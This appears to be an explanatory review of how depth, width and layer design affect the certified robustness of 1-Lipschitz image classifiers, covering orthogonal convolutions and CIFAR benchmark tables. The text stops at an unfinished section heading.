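# How Depth and Width Affect the Certified Accuracy of 1-Lipschitz Residual Networks

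## What is certified accuracy, and what is a 1-Lipschitz residual network?

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is one whose output never changes by more than its input, measured in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. Researchers build image classifiers with this property because they can then prove for each image, using a single run of the network (a forward pass), that no perturbation below a known size can change the predicted class. A classifier's certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that it labels correctly and with such a proof.

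A natural way to try to raise certified accuracy is to use a larger network. Ordinary image classifiers improved a great deal as they grew deeper (more layers) and wider (more channels in each layer). Residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input through a "skip" connection, made great depth trainable. Robust classifiers may need even more capacity. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth decision boundary takes d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input values. Yet several earlier groups had found that residual networks reached lower certified accuracy than plain convolutional ones, and most certified networks stayed small.

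### The certificate

Tiny perturbations can make otherwise very accurate classifiers give wrong answers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers around one small colour image. A conventional 56-layer residual network gave the correct class a lead of 10.2 points, but that lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network's prediction provably held out to about 0.24. The conventional network had a much larger lead, but a lead gives little assurance without a limit on how fast it can shrink.

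The Lipschitz constant supplies that limit. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest K that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. Any larger K also satisfies the inequality. A proof can therefore use an upper bound when the exact value is too hard to compute, but the resulting guarantee is smaller.

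A classifier computes one score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin is positive, the prediction cannot change within the distance

radius = margin / (√2 × K).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If the input moves by a distance ε, the vector of scores moves by at most Kε. If the correct class's score falls by a while a rival's rises by b, the margin between them shrinks by a + b. Since a and b are changes in two coordinates of the same vector, a² + b² is at most (Kε)². Under that limit, a + b is greatest when a and b both equal Kε/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 · Kε. Setting this equal to the margin and solving for ε gives the formula.

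If a 1-Lipschitz network scores the correct class for an image 0.45 above the runner-up, its certified radius for that image is 0.45 / 1.414 = 0.318. Papers usually state radii in 255ths, because image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which are rescaled to between 0 and 1 for the network. Here the radius is about 81/255, so the certificate covers perturbations of size 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282) but not 108/255 (0.424), which would require a margin of 0.60.

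If an input's certified radius is below 108/255, an attack of that size does not necessarily exist. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of prediction, and the true distance may be much larger. In a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for certification, the smallest perturbations an attack could find that changed the prediction were, at the median, 1.72 times the guaranteed radius.

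A tighter version of the certificate treats each pair of classes separately. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be the final layer's weight vectors for classes i and j, and let K′ bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before the final layer. The difference between the two class scores changes by at most ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ · K′ per unit of change in the input. If the weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ is √2 and the bound reduces to the simpler formula. If they point in similar directions, the pairwise bound is smaller and the certified radius is larger.

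### Certified accuracy and its radii

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate reaches that radius. The classification must be correct because a network can have a large certified radius around a confident but wrong prediction. At radius zero, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, the ordinary test accuracy. At any larger radius, it is a lower bound on the percentage of images on which the network is actually robust, because some robust images lack a certificate that reaches that radius.

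The guarantee is deterministic. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, and its certificates hold only with high probability. Hu, Zou and colleagues report that it needs 100,000 extra forward passes per image for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is why smoothing papers often certify only 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Their Lipschitz-based method certified all 50,000 in under a minute.

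Most Lipschitz papers report results at a radius of 36/255, and many add 72/255 and 108/255. Results at radius 1 follow a convention from the smoothing literature. The radius limits the Euclidean norm of the change to the whole image, so 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image to change by about two-thirds of a level each. A perturbation of this size is small to the human eye.

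Certified accuracies at radius 36/255 and radius 1 are not comparable. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.20 to certify at 36/255 and 1.41 to certify at 1. Researchers also train different networks for the two radii. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained one model for each radius, raising the radius during training to 1.5 times the test radius. In their table, an earlier architecture with 51 million parameters in both cases has a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 35.0% at 36/255 and 14.2% at 1. Its clean accuracy is also lower at the larger radius, 18.8% compared with 45.6%, because a network trained for that radius has to keep its classes much further apart.

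Rankings can also change between the smaller radii, where all of a design's figures usually come from a single model. On CIFAR-10, two designs called CPL and AOL have nearly equal certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with 64.4% and 64.0%, but at 108/255 CPL has 33.0% and AOL has 49.0%. CPL is more accurate on clean images, with 78.5% to AOL's 71.6%. Which design is more robust depends on the radius, and whether a larger network beats a smaller one may also depend on it.

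### From layers to a whole network

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical, so researchers bound it layer by layer. When one function is applied after another, the constant of the composition is at most the product of their constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this rule in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, and also prove that the constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. Applying the first rule across all layers gives the layerwise product bound. The constant of a linear layer, including a convolution, is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1.

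The product bound is valid but often very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product bound is 4, yet the two layers together return every input unchanged and their true constant is 1. The bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. The bound gets looser with depth because small excesses compound, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of 6.7. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the bound with the steepest slope they could find in a small convolutional network. The bound was about 40 times that slope after ordinary training and 1.42 times after training that penalised the bound.

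Orthogonal layers remove this slack. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation or a reflection does. Its weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. A stack of such layers doesn't stretch or shrink any direction, so the product of the layers' constants, 1, is the stack's actual Lipschitz constant. Dividing an arbitrary weight matrix by its spectral norm also gives a constant of 1, but the result can still shrink vectors in every direction except the one the matrix stretches most, so a signal can fade over many layers. The gradient, which travels backwards through the network during training, can fade in the same way. Designers of orthogonal layers wanted the gradient to keep its length too, a property called gradient norm preservation.

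A layer can preserve distances exactly only if it has at least as many outputs as inputs. A layer that reduces the number of channels can still have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it must map some input directions to zero.

The activations between the layers can also shorten vectors. ReLU turns the pair (−1, 2) into (0, 2), which reduces its length from 2.24 to 2. The MinMax activation instead sorts each pair of values, so (−1, 2) becomes (2, −1) and the length stays the same. GroupSort is an activation that sorts values within groups, and MinMax is GroupSort with groups of two. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson point out that rotating the values, taking the absolute value of half of them, and rotating back gives exactly MinMax. For a pair (a, b), the rotated coordinates are the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, and the absolute value is applied to the difference.

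### Constraint or penalty

One of two common ways to obtain a network with a useful Lipschitz bound is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz by construction. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix, and a fixed formula turns it into a matrix that is always orthogonal or always has a spectral norm of at most 1. The network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at every step of training. These formulas take time and memory, especially for convolutions, where several of them require a Fourier transform in every layer.

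Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced the other way, GloRo, which puts no constraint on any layer. During training, GloRo estimates each layer's spectral norm by the power method: it multiplies a vector repeatedly by the layer and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. The product of these estimates goes into one additional score, for an artificial class written ⊥. If j is the class with the highest score, fᵢ the score of class i, and Kⱼᵢ the pairwise bound described above, then

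score of ⊥ = the largest value of fᵢ(x) + ε · Kⱼᵢ over all i ≠ j.

This is the highest score any other class could reach relative to class j after a perturbation of size ε. If class j still has the higher score, its prediction is certified at radius ε. If ⊥ has the higher score, the network abstains. Because ⊥ is never the correct label, an ordinary classification loss penalises both wrong answers and correct answers that are not certified. Training therefore lowers the Lipschitz bound where a high bound improves accuracy too little to justify it. After training, the bound needs computing only once for all images and radii.

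The Lipschitz constant of a GloRo network may not be close to 1, but dividing all its scores by the Lipschitz bound makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions or certified radii. For example, a margin of 4.5 with a bound of 10 gives the same radius, 0.318, as a margin of 0.45 with a bound of 1. Both families can therefore be included in the same comparison.

GloRo's certificates can be wrong for numerical reasons. The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the bound too small and the certified radii too large. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and co-workers, who formally verified a certifier of this kind and found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, they obtained certificates for 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although the model had many adversarial examples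 within that radius. The error can therefore be severe, but this result doesn't show how far off the published figures might be, and enough iterations make the underestimate small. Networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction have a milder form of the same problem because computers store their weights with limited precision.

### Residual blocks with a bound

An ordinary skip connection, x + g(x), has only the loose bound 1 + (Lipschitz constant of the branch g), because constants add when functions add, even though the two terms rarely point the same way. Four other forms recur in the literature, and they keep the bound low or make it easy to compute:

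- The averaged skip, αx + (1 − α)g(x) with α between 0 and 1, has a constant of at most 1 whenever g does.
- The linear residual block, x + Conv(x), has no nonlinearity inside it, so it amounts to a single convolution whose spectral norm the power method can estimate directly, and the activation (usually MinMax) follows the addition.
- The convex potential layer, or CPL, x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b), which Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, divides its branch by the square of the spectral norm ‖W‖ and has a constant of at most 1.
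- The SLL layer, x − 2WᵀD⁻¹σ(Wx + b), replaces that single divisor by a diagonal matrix D, which it computes from the absolute entries of WWᵀ and, in the full version, a set of learned weights.

In the last two forms, σ is the activation and b is a vector of learned offsets. Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, state the condition for a residual layer of this kind to be 1-Lipschitz: σ must act on each value separately, be 1-Lipschitz itself, and never decrease. ReLU meets this condition, but MinMax does not because it acts on pairs of values. This is one reason why CPL and SLL networks use ReLU inside the branch, while networks of linear residual blocks use MinMax outside it.

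### Counting depth, width and classes

LiResNet, the network that Hu, Zou and colleagues built from linear residual blocks, has four parts, a layout that recurs in later work. A stem turns the image into a 16 × 16 grid of positions with W channels each. A backbone of L blocks then transforms this grid without changing its size. A neck condenses the result into one vector, and a head computes the class scores. LiResNet model names describe only the backbone, so 12L512W means 12 blocks of 512 channels. *LipNeXt* writes the letters first, as in L32W1024. Depth here is the number of blocks, not layers, and a block may hold more than one layer. A linear residual block has one convolution, while the ordinary residual block that Hu, Zou and colleagues used for comparison has two.

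The number of parameters in the stack grows as L × W², so doubling the depth doubles it and doubling the width quadruples it. Each convolution connects every input channel to every output channel, which makes W² connections, and with 3 × 3 filters each connection has nine weights. The stack of 12L512W therefore has 12 × 9 × 512², or about 28 million, of the 49 million weights reported for the whole network. *LipNeXt* has almost no parameters outside its stack, so at 32 blocks, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels increases the whole network from 64 million parameters to 256 million. With a fixed number of parameters, halving the width therefore allows four times as many blocks.

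Total parameter count is a less reliable measure of size. Hu, Zou and colleagues give 86 million parameters for their ImageNet model, whereas *LipNeXt* lists 51 million with the same accuracy figures. In small models, the neck and head can also have more parameters than the stack. The stack in 6L128W has under 1 million of the 5 million parameters, so comparing total counts shows little about what the blocks contribute.

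Nearly all the evidence comes from four image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100, both with images of 32 × 32 pixels. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 × 64. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and certified networks usually process its images at 224 × 224. Some scaling experiments use a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes to save computation, and accuracy is higher on this subset than on the full set. Hu, Zou and colleagues tested the effect of class count by training on subsets of 100 to 1,000 ImageNet classes at radius 1. Going from 100 to 1,000 classes lowered the accuracy of a conventionally trained network by about 10 points, while both the clean and certified accuracy of the certified network fell by about 30.

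## Did deeper networks certify more images once their gradients were preserved?

Adding layers helped ordinary image classifiers a lot but certified ones very little. Researchers first blamed fading gradients. In a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers, the gradient shrinks as it travels back from the output, so the layers near the input barely learn, and each extra layer makes this worse. If that is the cause, certified accuracy should rise with depth once the layers preserve the gradient's length. From 2019, several groups built such layers for convolutional networks, and groups at the University of Maryland and the University of Illinois used them to train networks of 5 to 40 layers.

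### How a gradient fades

Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. Backpropagation computes this vector one layer at a time, starting at the output. Suppose a layer turns x into y, and J is the matrix of its slopes at x (its Jacobian). If g is the gradient that arrives at the layer's output, the chain rule gives the gradient at its input as Jᵀg. A matrix and its transpose have the same largest stretch, and for J that stretch is at most the layer's Lipschitz constant K. Therefore

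‖Jᵀg‖ ≤ K · ‖g‖.

With K = 1, the layer can keep or reduce the gradient's length but never increase it. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) write out this inequality in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* and call the effect gradient norm attenuation. They credit its discovery to Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), who studied fully connected networks in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*.

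Small losses in gradient length compound across layers. If each layer shortens the gradient by 10%, 59% of its length remains after 5 layers, 12% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. With a 1% loss per layer, 67% remains after 40. An ordinary network can make up for a loss in one layer by amplifying the gradient in another, but a network made only of 1-Lipschitz layers cannot.

Fading gradients slow learning because every layer usually has the same learning rate. In the 40-layer example, the gradient at the first layer is about 68 times smaller than at the output, so a rate high enough for the first layer would be far too high for the last.

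Shrinking gradients also make the certificate too conservative, because the certified radius assumes that the scores can change as fast as the input does. If each of 40 layers shortens every vector to 0.9 of its length, the scores change at no more than 1.5% of that speed. Suppose two images of different classes are 10 apart. To certify both at radius 36/255, the network needs a margin of 0.20 for the correct class at each, so the difference between the two class scores must change by 0.40 from one image to the other. With a true Lipschitz constant of 0.015, the difference can change by at most √2 × 0.015 × 10 = 0.21, so the network cannot certify both. With a constant of 1, it could change by up to 14.

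### Why ReLU and spectral normalisation shorten gradients

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones, so backpropagation sets to zero every gradient entry that belongs to a negative value. For example, if the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, and the first value was negative, the gradient becomes (0, 0.8), with length 0.8. When half of the values are negative and the gradient is spread evenly over all the values, each ReLU layer reduces the gradient's length to about 71%. After 40 such layers, about a millionth of the original length would be left.

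A network can avoid this loss by keeping most of its values positive, but ReLU passes positive values on unchanged, so the network becomes close to linear. According to Li and colleagues, Anil, Lucas and Grosse found in practice that ReLU networks under a Lipschitz constraint could not use their full nonlinear capacity because they had to keep the gradient from shrinking.

Spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, causes a similar loss in the linear layers. A matrix that stretches three perpendicular directions by 2, 1 and 0.5 stretches them by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 after the division. Li and colleagues note that spectrally normalised layers tend to lose expressive power during training as their smaller stretch factors vanish. Some methods replace the spectral norm of a convolution with the norm of its reshaped filter, which takes less computation. But this gives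 only a loose upper bound on the spectral norm, which pushes training towards convolutions that shrink their inputs even more.

GroupSort, the activation that Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed, only reorders its inputs. As they point out, its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. MinMax, the version for pairs, passes the gradient (0.6, 0.8) back either unchanged or as (0.8, 0.6), and both have length 1.

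Li and colleagues call a layer with Jacobian J gradient norm preserving if ‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every vector g with one entry per output. If the layer has equally many inputs and outputs, J must be orthogonal. A stack of such layers is also gradient norm preserving. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can satisfy the definition too, because it can discard part of its input and still pass every gradient back without changing its norm. A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot, because some gradients point in directions that no change of the input can produce.

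### Four ways to make a convolution orthogonal

Orthogonalising an ordinary weight matrix is a standard calculation. A convolution is harder to orthogonalise because it applies the same small filter at every position of the image. Written as a single matrix, a convolution with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or 4.3 billion entries. Orthogonalising this matrix directly is infeasible, and the result would generally no longer be a convolution with a small filter.

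Li and colleagues' Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP) builds the filter from small orthogonal pieces. Each piece uses a projection matrix P to split the channel vector v at every position into two perpendicular parts, Pv and v − Pv. The piece leaves one part in place and moves the other to the neighbouring position, so the total length stays the same. A 3 × 3 filter combines two vertical pieces, two horizontal pieces and one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels.

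Gradient descent cannot change the number of directions that P keeps in BCOP, because it changes weights gradually and that number must be whole. Li and colleagues prove that even the orthogonal 2 × 2 convolutions with n channels fall into at least 2(n + 1)² disconnected sets, which is 8,450 sets for 64 channels, and training stays in the set where it starts. They show that with twice as many channels, a single set can represent every convolution that BCOP could build with the original number, but this takes four times as many parameters. BCOP also cannot represent every orthogonal 2-D convolution.

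Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used a formula that turns any square matrix B into an orthogonal one:

W = (I − B + Bᵀ)(I + B − Bᵀ)⁻¹.

The difference B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning its transpose is its negative. Such a matrix behaves like an imaginary number iθ, and the formula corresponds to (1 − iθ)/(1 + iθ), which always has absolute value 1. To apply the formula to convolutions, Trockman and Kolter use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate small matrix multiplication for each frequency. The layer orthogonalises each matrix, which requires one matrix inverse per frequency. The resulting filter generally covers the whole image, so the network applies it in the frequency domain, as Brau and colleagues explain, which requires a forward and an inverse Fourier transform in every layer.

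Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, start from the same kind of matrix but take its exponential. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, just as e^(iθ) always has absolute value 1. Their layer, SOC, subtracts a flipped copy of a filter from the filter itself to make it skew-symmetric, then adds up the series

x + Ax + A²x/2 + A³x/6 + …

by applying the convolution A repeatedly. Cutting off the series after k terms causes an error of at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!. In their trained networks, ‖A‖ stayed below 1.8, so the 12 terms that they use for evaluation leave an error of at most 0.0000024 per layer. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, calculate that 40 such layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.0001. For speed, training uses only 6 terms. The same formula then allows an error of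 up to 0.047 per layer, so during training SOC preserves gradients only approximately.

The repeated convolutions also make SOC slow to evaluate. *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) lists two further limits. SOC is biased towards layers that change their input little, because the exponential is close to the identity when the weights are small. It also cannot produce every orthogonal map, because for matrices the exponential yields only those with determinant +1, which excludes reflections.

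Layer-wise Orthogonal Training (LOT), their own method, computes

W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V

from an unconstrained filter V. For a single number, this means dividing v by its absolute value, which leaves 1 or −1. Multiplying V by a constant has no effect on W, and any orthogonal convolution can result, since an orthogonal V comes out unchanged. LOT also works in the frequency domain, where it finds the inverse square root with ten steps of Newton's iteration. This takes considerable time and memory at each training step, and the iteration is sometimes unstable at the usual 32-bit precision. For evaluation, Xu and colleagues therefore compute W once, at 64-bit precision, and store it.

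### Certified accuracy from 5 to 40 layers

Singla and Feizi tested depth on LipConvnet, a convolutional network without skip connections. It has five stages, each ending with a layer that halves the height and width of the grid. Extra depth comes from adding layers before the halving layer that keep the number of channels constant. LipConvnet-5 has only the five halving layers and a final fully connected layer that computes the class scores. LipConvnet-40 has seven more layers in each stage, with 32 channels in the first stage and 512 in the last. At 9W² weights per layer, these extra layers add about 22 million weights to the SOC version. The channel counts are the same at every depth, so the test varies depth at a fixed width.

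The tables below give certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The figures for BCOP and the original SOC come from Singla and Feizi, who trained every network for 200 epochs. The "improved SOC" figures come from the follow-up by Singla and colleagues, which added a new activation, a regulariser that rewards larger margins and, on CIFAR-100, a less restrictive last layer. Xu and colleagues used the same additions for LOT and put an averaged skip connection, ½x + ½f(x), around its intermediate layers. The tables omit Cayley layers. Singla and colleagues ran them in the same networks but chose SOC as their main baseline because it performed better than Cayley and BCOP.

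Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 (%):

| Layers | BCOP | SOC | Improved SOC | LOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.01 | 59.16 | 60.37 | 62.07 |
| 10 | 58.48 | 60.82 | 62.57 | 63.12 |
| 15 | 57.39 | 61.30 | 62.96 | 63.84 |
| 20 | 52.10 | 61.92 | 62.63 | 64.30 |
| 25 | 49.92 | 60.18 | 61.98 | 64.49 |
| 30 | 43.39 | 59.04 | 60.64 | 64.36 |
| 35 | 41.72 | 58.44 | 61.30 | 63.55 |
| 40 | 38.87 | 54.36 | 59.04 | 63.50 |

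Certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 36/255 (%):

| Layers | BCOP | SOC | Improved SOC | LOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.67 | 27.82 | 32.99 | 34.77 |
| 10 | 27.75 | 29.39 | 34.53 | 34.82 |
| 15 | 26.17 | 28.79 | 34.54 | 34.90 |
| 20 | 22.50 | 29.18 | 34.77 | 35.21 |
| 25 | 16.34 | 28.59 | 34.09 | 35.23 |
| 30 | 14.03 | 28.74 | 34.17 | 35.54 |
| 35 | 10.33 | 28.31 | 33.64 | 34.99 |
| 40 | 8.66 | 27.98 | 32.57 | 34.59 |

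BCOP's certified accuracy fell as networks got deeper. On CIFAR-10 it held steady up to 10 layers, then dropped almost 20 points by 40 layers. On CIFAR-100 it fell with every increase in depth, from 28.7% to 8.7%.

The original SOC's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose 2.8 points between 5 and 20 layers, with more than half of the gain coming by 10 layers. It then fell, and the 40-layer network was 7.6 points below the 20-layer one and 4.8 points below the 5-layer one. Singla and Feizi describe SOC's performance as largely consistent across depths. That is fair for CIFAR-100, where every figure lies between 27.8% and 29.4%, but not for CIFAR-10.

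The improved SOC follows the same pattern with depth, at higher certified accuracy. Its best CIFAR-10 figure, at 15 layers, is 2.6 points above the 5-layer figure, and the 40-layer figure is 1.3 points below it. On CIFAR-100 it gains 1.8 points by 20 layers and ends slightly lower than it began.

LOT kept its certified accuracy best as depth increased. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose by 2.4 points between 5 and 25 layers, or 242 of the 10,000 test images, and at 40 layers it was still 1.4 points higher than at 5. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.8 points by 30 layers but lost all of that gain by 40.

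Differences of half a point or less in these tables mean little, because each entry is a single figure with no spread reported over repeated training runs. Both Maryland papers report the 20-layer SOC network with MinMax on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 76.43% and 76.90% and certified accuracies of 61.92% and 61.87%. By that measure, SOC's drop at 40 layers is real, while LOT's small changes on CIFAR-100 could be noise.

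Depth helped slightly more at a larger radius, 108/255, on CIFAR-10. LOT's certified accuracy rose from 33.99% at 5 layers to 37.32% at 25, then fell to 36.06% at the greatest depth. The improved SOC rose from 32.38% to 36.04% at 20 layers, then fell to 32.87%. As at 36/255, both methods did best at moderate depth.

Both groups emphasised that their lead over the earlier method grew with depth, but this does not mean that depth helped the newer method. At 40 layers, SOC is 15.5 points ahead of BCOP on CIFAR-10, but SOC is worse at 40 layers than at 5. LOT's lead over the improved SOC grows from 1.7 points at 5 layers to 4.5 at 40. About half of that increase comes from LOT improving and half from SOC declining.

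The extra layers also slowed training. An epoch of SOC training on CIFAR-10 took 31 seconds with 5 layers and 145 seconds with 40, while an epoch of BCOP training rose from 96 to 295 seconds. These results date from 2021 and 2022, and much larger networks, including the *LipNeXt* models of 2026, have since surpassed them.

### Early results with skip connections

Skip connections solved a similar problem in ordinary networks, because the gradient can travel back along the skip without passing through the layers. Singla and Feizi put orthogonal convolutions into ordinary residual networks and trained them for clean accuracy alone. With BCOP, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.38% with 18 layers to 93.79% with 34, whereas the plain LipConvnet with BCOP lost accuracy as it got deeper. SOC beat BCOP by 1.9 points of clean accuracy with 18 layers and 0.7 with 34, compared with 11.5 in the plain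 40-layer network. Singla and Feizi suggest that the choice of convolution mattered less because the skips let the gradient flow relatively freely.

Those networks had no certificates, and useful ones would have been hard to obtain. A block with an ordinary skip connection has a Lipschitz bound of 2 when its branch is 1-Lipschitz. A 34-layer residual network has 16 such blocks, so the layerwise product bound would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536, even if everything else in the network had a Lipschitz constant of 1.

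Xu and colleagues tested a skip that keeps the bound at 1. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the averaged skip, using MinMax and leaving out the later additions to the loss and activation:

| Convolution | Skip | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | no | 76.90 | 61.87 | 45.79 | 31.08 |
| SOC | yes | 76.97 | 61.76 | 45.46 | 30.29 |
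| LOT | no | 77.16 | 62.14 | 45.78 | 30.95 |
| LOT | yes | 77.86 | 63.54 | 47.15 | 32.12 |

The skip left SOC's certified accuracy almost unchanged at 36/255 and lowered it by 0.8 points at 108/255. With LOT, it raised certified accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points at all three radii.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the series that SOC computes. Its first two terms, x + Ax, already form a skip connection, so adding another helps little, whereas LOT has nothing similar. When they plotted the training loss of LOT networks along two random directions in weight space, the surface was very rough without skip connections and much smoother with them. They had added the skips, and initialized the constant-width layers to the identity, because they found that deep LOT networks had difficulty converging.

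The table also casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' explanation of LOT's lead over SOC. They attribute the lead, and its growth with depth, to greater expressiveness and an unbiased choice of orthogonal maps. But at 36/255, LOT is only 0.3 points ahead of SOC without skips and 1.7 points ahead with them, so most of the lead at 20 layers comes from the skips. The paper's main tables include no 40-layer LOT network without skips, so they don't show how much LOT's stability at that depth depends on them.

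The early evidence on skip connections is therefore mixed and covers only the averaged form. Hu, Zou and colleagues later directly compared plain networks with other kinds of residual network.

### Was the gradient's length the real limit?

The averaged skip bears on the gradient explanation because it can shorten the gradient. If W is orthogonal and turns a vector by an angle θ, the average of the vector and its turned copy has cos(θ/2) times the original length. The length is unchanged when W is the identity, falls to 87% of the original at 60 degrees, and falls to zero at 180 degrees.

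A 40-layer LipConvnet has 35 constant-width layers that can take an averaged skip. If each of them turned the gradient by 10 degrees, the gradient would keep 87% of its length after all 35. If each turned it by 60 degrees, it would keep less than 1%. A LOT network with averaged skips therefore preserves its gradient only as long as its layers stay close to the identity, which is the bias that Xu and colleagues criticise in SOC. Yet this network held up best at 40 layers.

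BCOP also fits the explanation poorly, because its layers preserve the gradient's length by design, yet it still lost about 20 points on both datasets. Singla and Feizi point to several possible causes. Training must keep many matrices orthogonal at once, which is a hard optimisation problem. BCOP also builds its filters from projection matrices that it computes only approximately, with no bound on the resulting error. In a deep network, such errors could accumulate until the layers no longer preserve gradients well, which would explain part of BCOP's decline. The published tables do not separate these causes.

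The activation experiments by Singla and colleagues are clearer because they change the network without changing whether it preserves gradients. MinMax swaps the two values of a pair if the second is larger, which is the same as reflecting the pair across the 45-degree line. Householder, the new activation, also reflects pairs but learns the angle of the line. Both preserve the gradient exactly, so if gradient length were the only limit on deep networks, replacing one with the other should make little difference at any depth.

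The Householder activation made a large difference in the deepest networks. On CIFAR-10, it raised SOC's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.9 points with 5 layers and 3.7 points with 40, but made no difference with 20. The gain at 40 layers recovered just under half of what SOC had lost between 20 and 40 layers. On CIFAR-100, where both versions also had the less restrictive last layer, the activation added 0.7 points with 5 layers and 3.1 with 40. Something other than the gradient's length was limiting the deep SOC networks, possibly the activation's flexibility, how easily training finds good weights, or both.

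Clean accuracy fell as well. SOC with MinMax dropped from 76.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images at 15 layers to 71.6% at 40, so some of the lost certificates belong to images that the deeper network misclassified. The published tables list only test accuracy, so they don't show whether the deeper networks fitted the training images less well or fitted them equally well but generalised worse.

Preserving gradients probably made these depths trainable. SOC and LOT networks with 40 layers classified more than 70% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and the 0.9 example shows how little gradient would remain at that depth in a network with ordinary losses. None of these experiments includes a 40-layer network with spectral normalisation and ReLU for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Certified accuracy rose only slightly with depth. At 36/255, the largest gain by any method over its own 5-layer version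 was 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100, and most of the gain had disappeared by 40 layers, except with LOT on CIFAR-10.

Changes at a fixed depth raised certified accuracy more than added layers did. On CIFAR-100, the follow-up's additions raised the certified accuracy of the 5-layer SOC network from 27.9% to 33.0%, about three times the largest gain any method got from added depth. Most of the improvement came from relaxing the constraint on the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores.

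## Does the bounded output range hold back certified accuracy?

The large gain from relaxing the last layer suggests that part of the problem lies at the network's output. At any depth, a 1-Lipschitz network can move its class scores only as far apart as the distances between images allow. The usual training loss comes close to zero only when the scores are far apart. If the loss requires more separation than the network can produce, training keeps adjusting the network for images it already classifies correctly, and extra layers cannot change that. Several groups have therefore changed the loss or the scale of the scores.

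### The limit on margins

Take an image x of class A and an image x′ of class B, at a distance d from each other. The margin at x is at most A's score minus B's, because B is one of A's rivals, and the margin at x′ is at most B's score minus A's. Adding the two gives

margin(x) + margin(x′) ≤ [f_A(x) − f_A(x′)] + [f_B(x′) − f_B(x)].

Each bracket is the change in one class score between the two images. The score vector changes by at most d, so the changes in two scores can add up to at most √2 · d, by the same argument that gives the certified radius. The derivation uses only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so the limit is the same at every depth and width.

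Dividing the margins by √2 gives certified radii, which add up to at most d. This limit holds for any classifier, because two balls in which it gives different answers cannot overlap. Brau and colleagues describe the two-class case, where the difference between the scores, once scaled to be 1-Lipschitz, is at most the distance to the decision boundary. The two are equal near the boundary if the scaled difference has a slope of exactly 1 there. A network can therefore have small margins and still have the largest possible certified radii. The difficulty comes from the loss, which depends on the absolute size of the margins.

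### Cross-entropy at small margins

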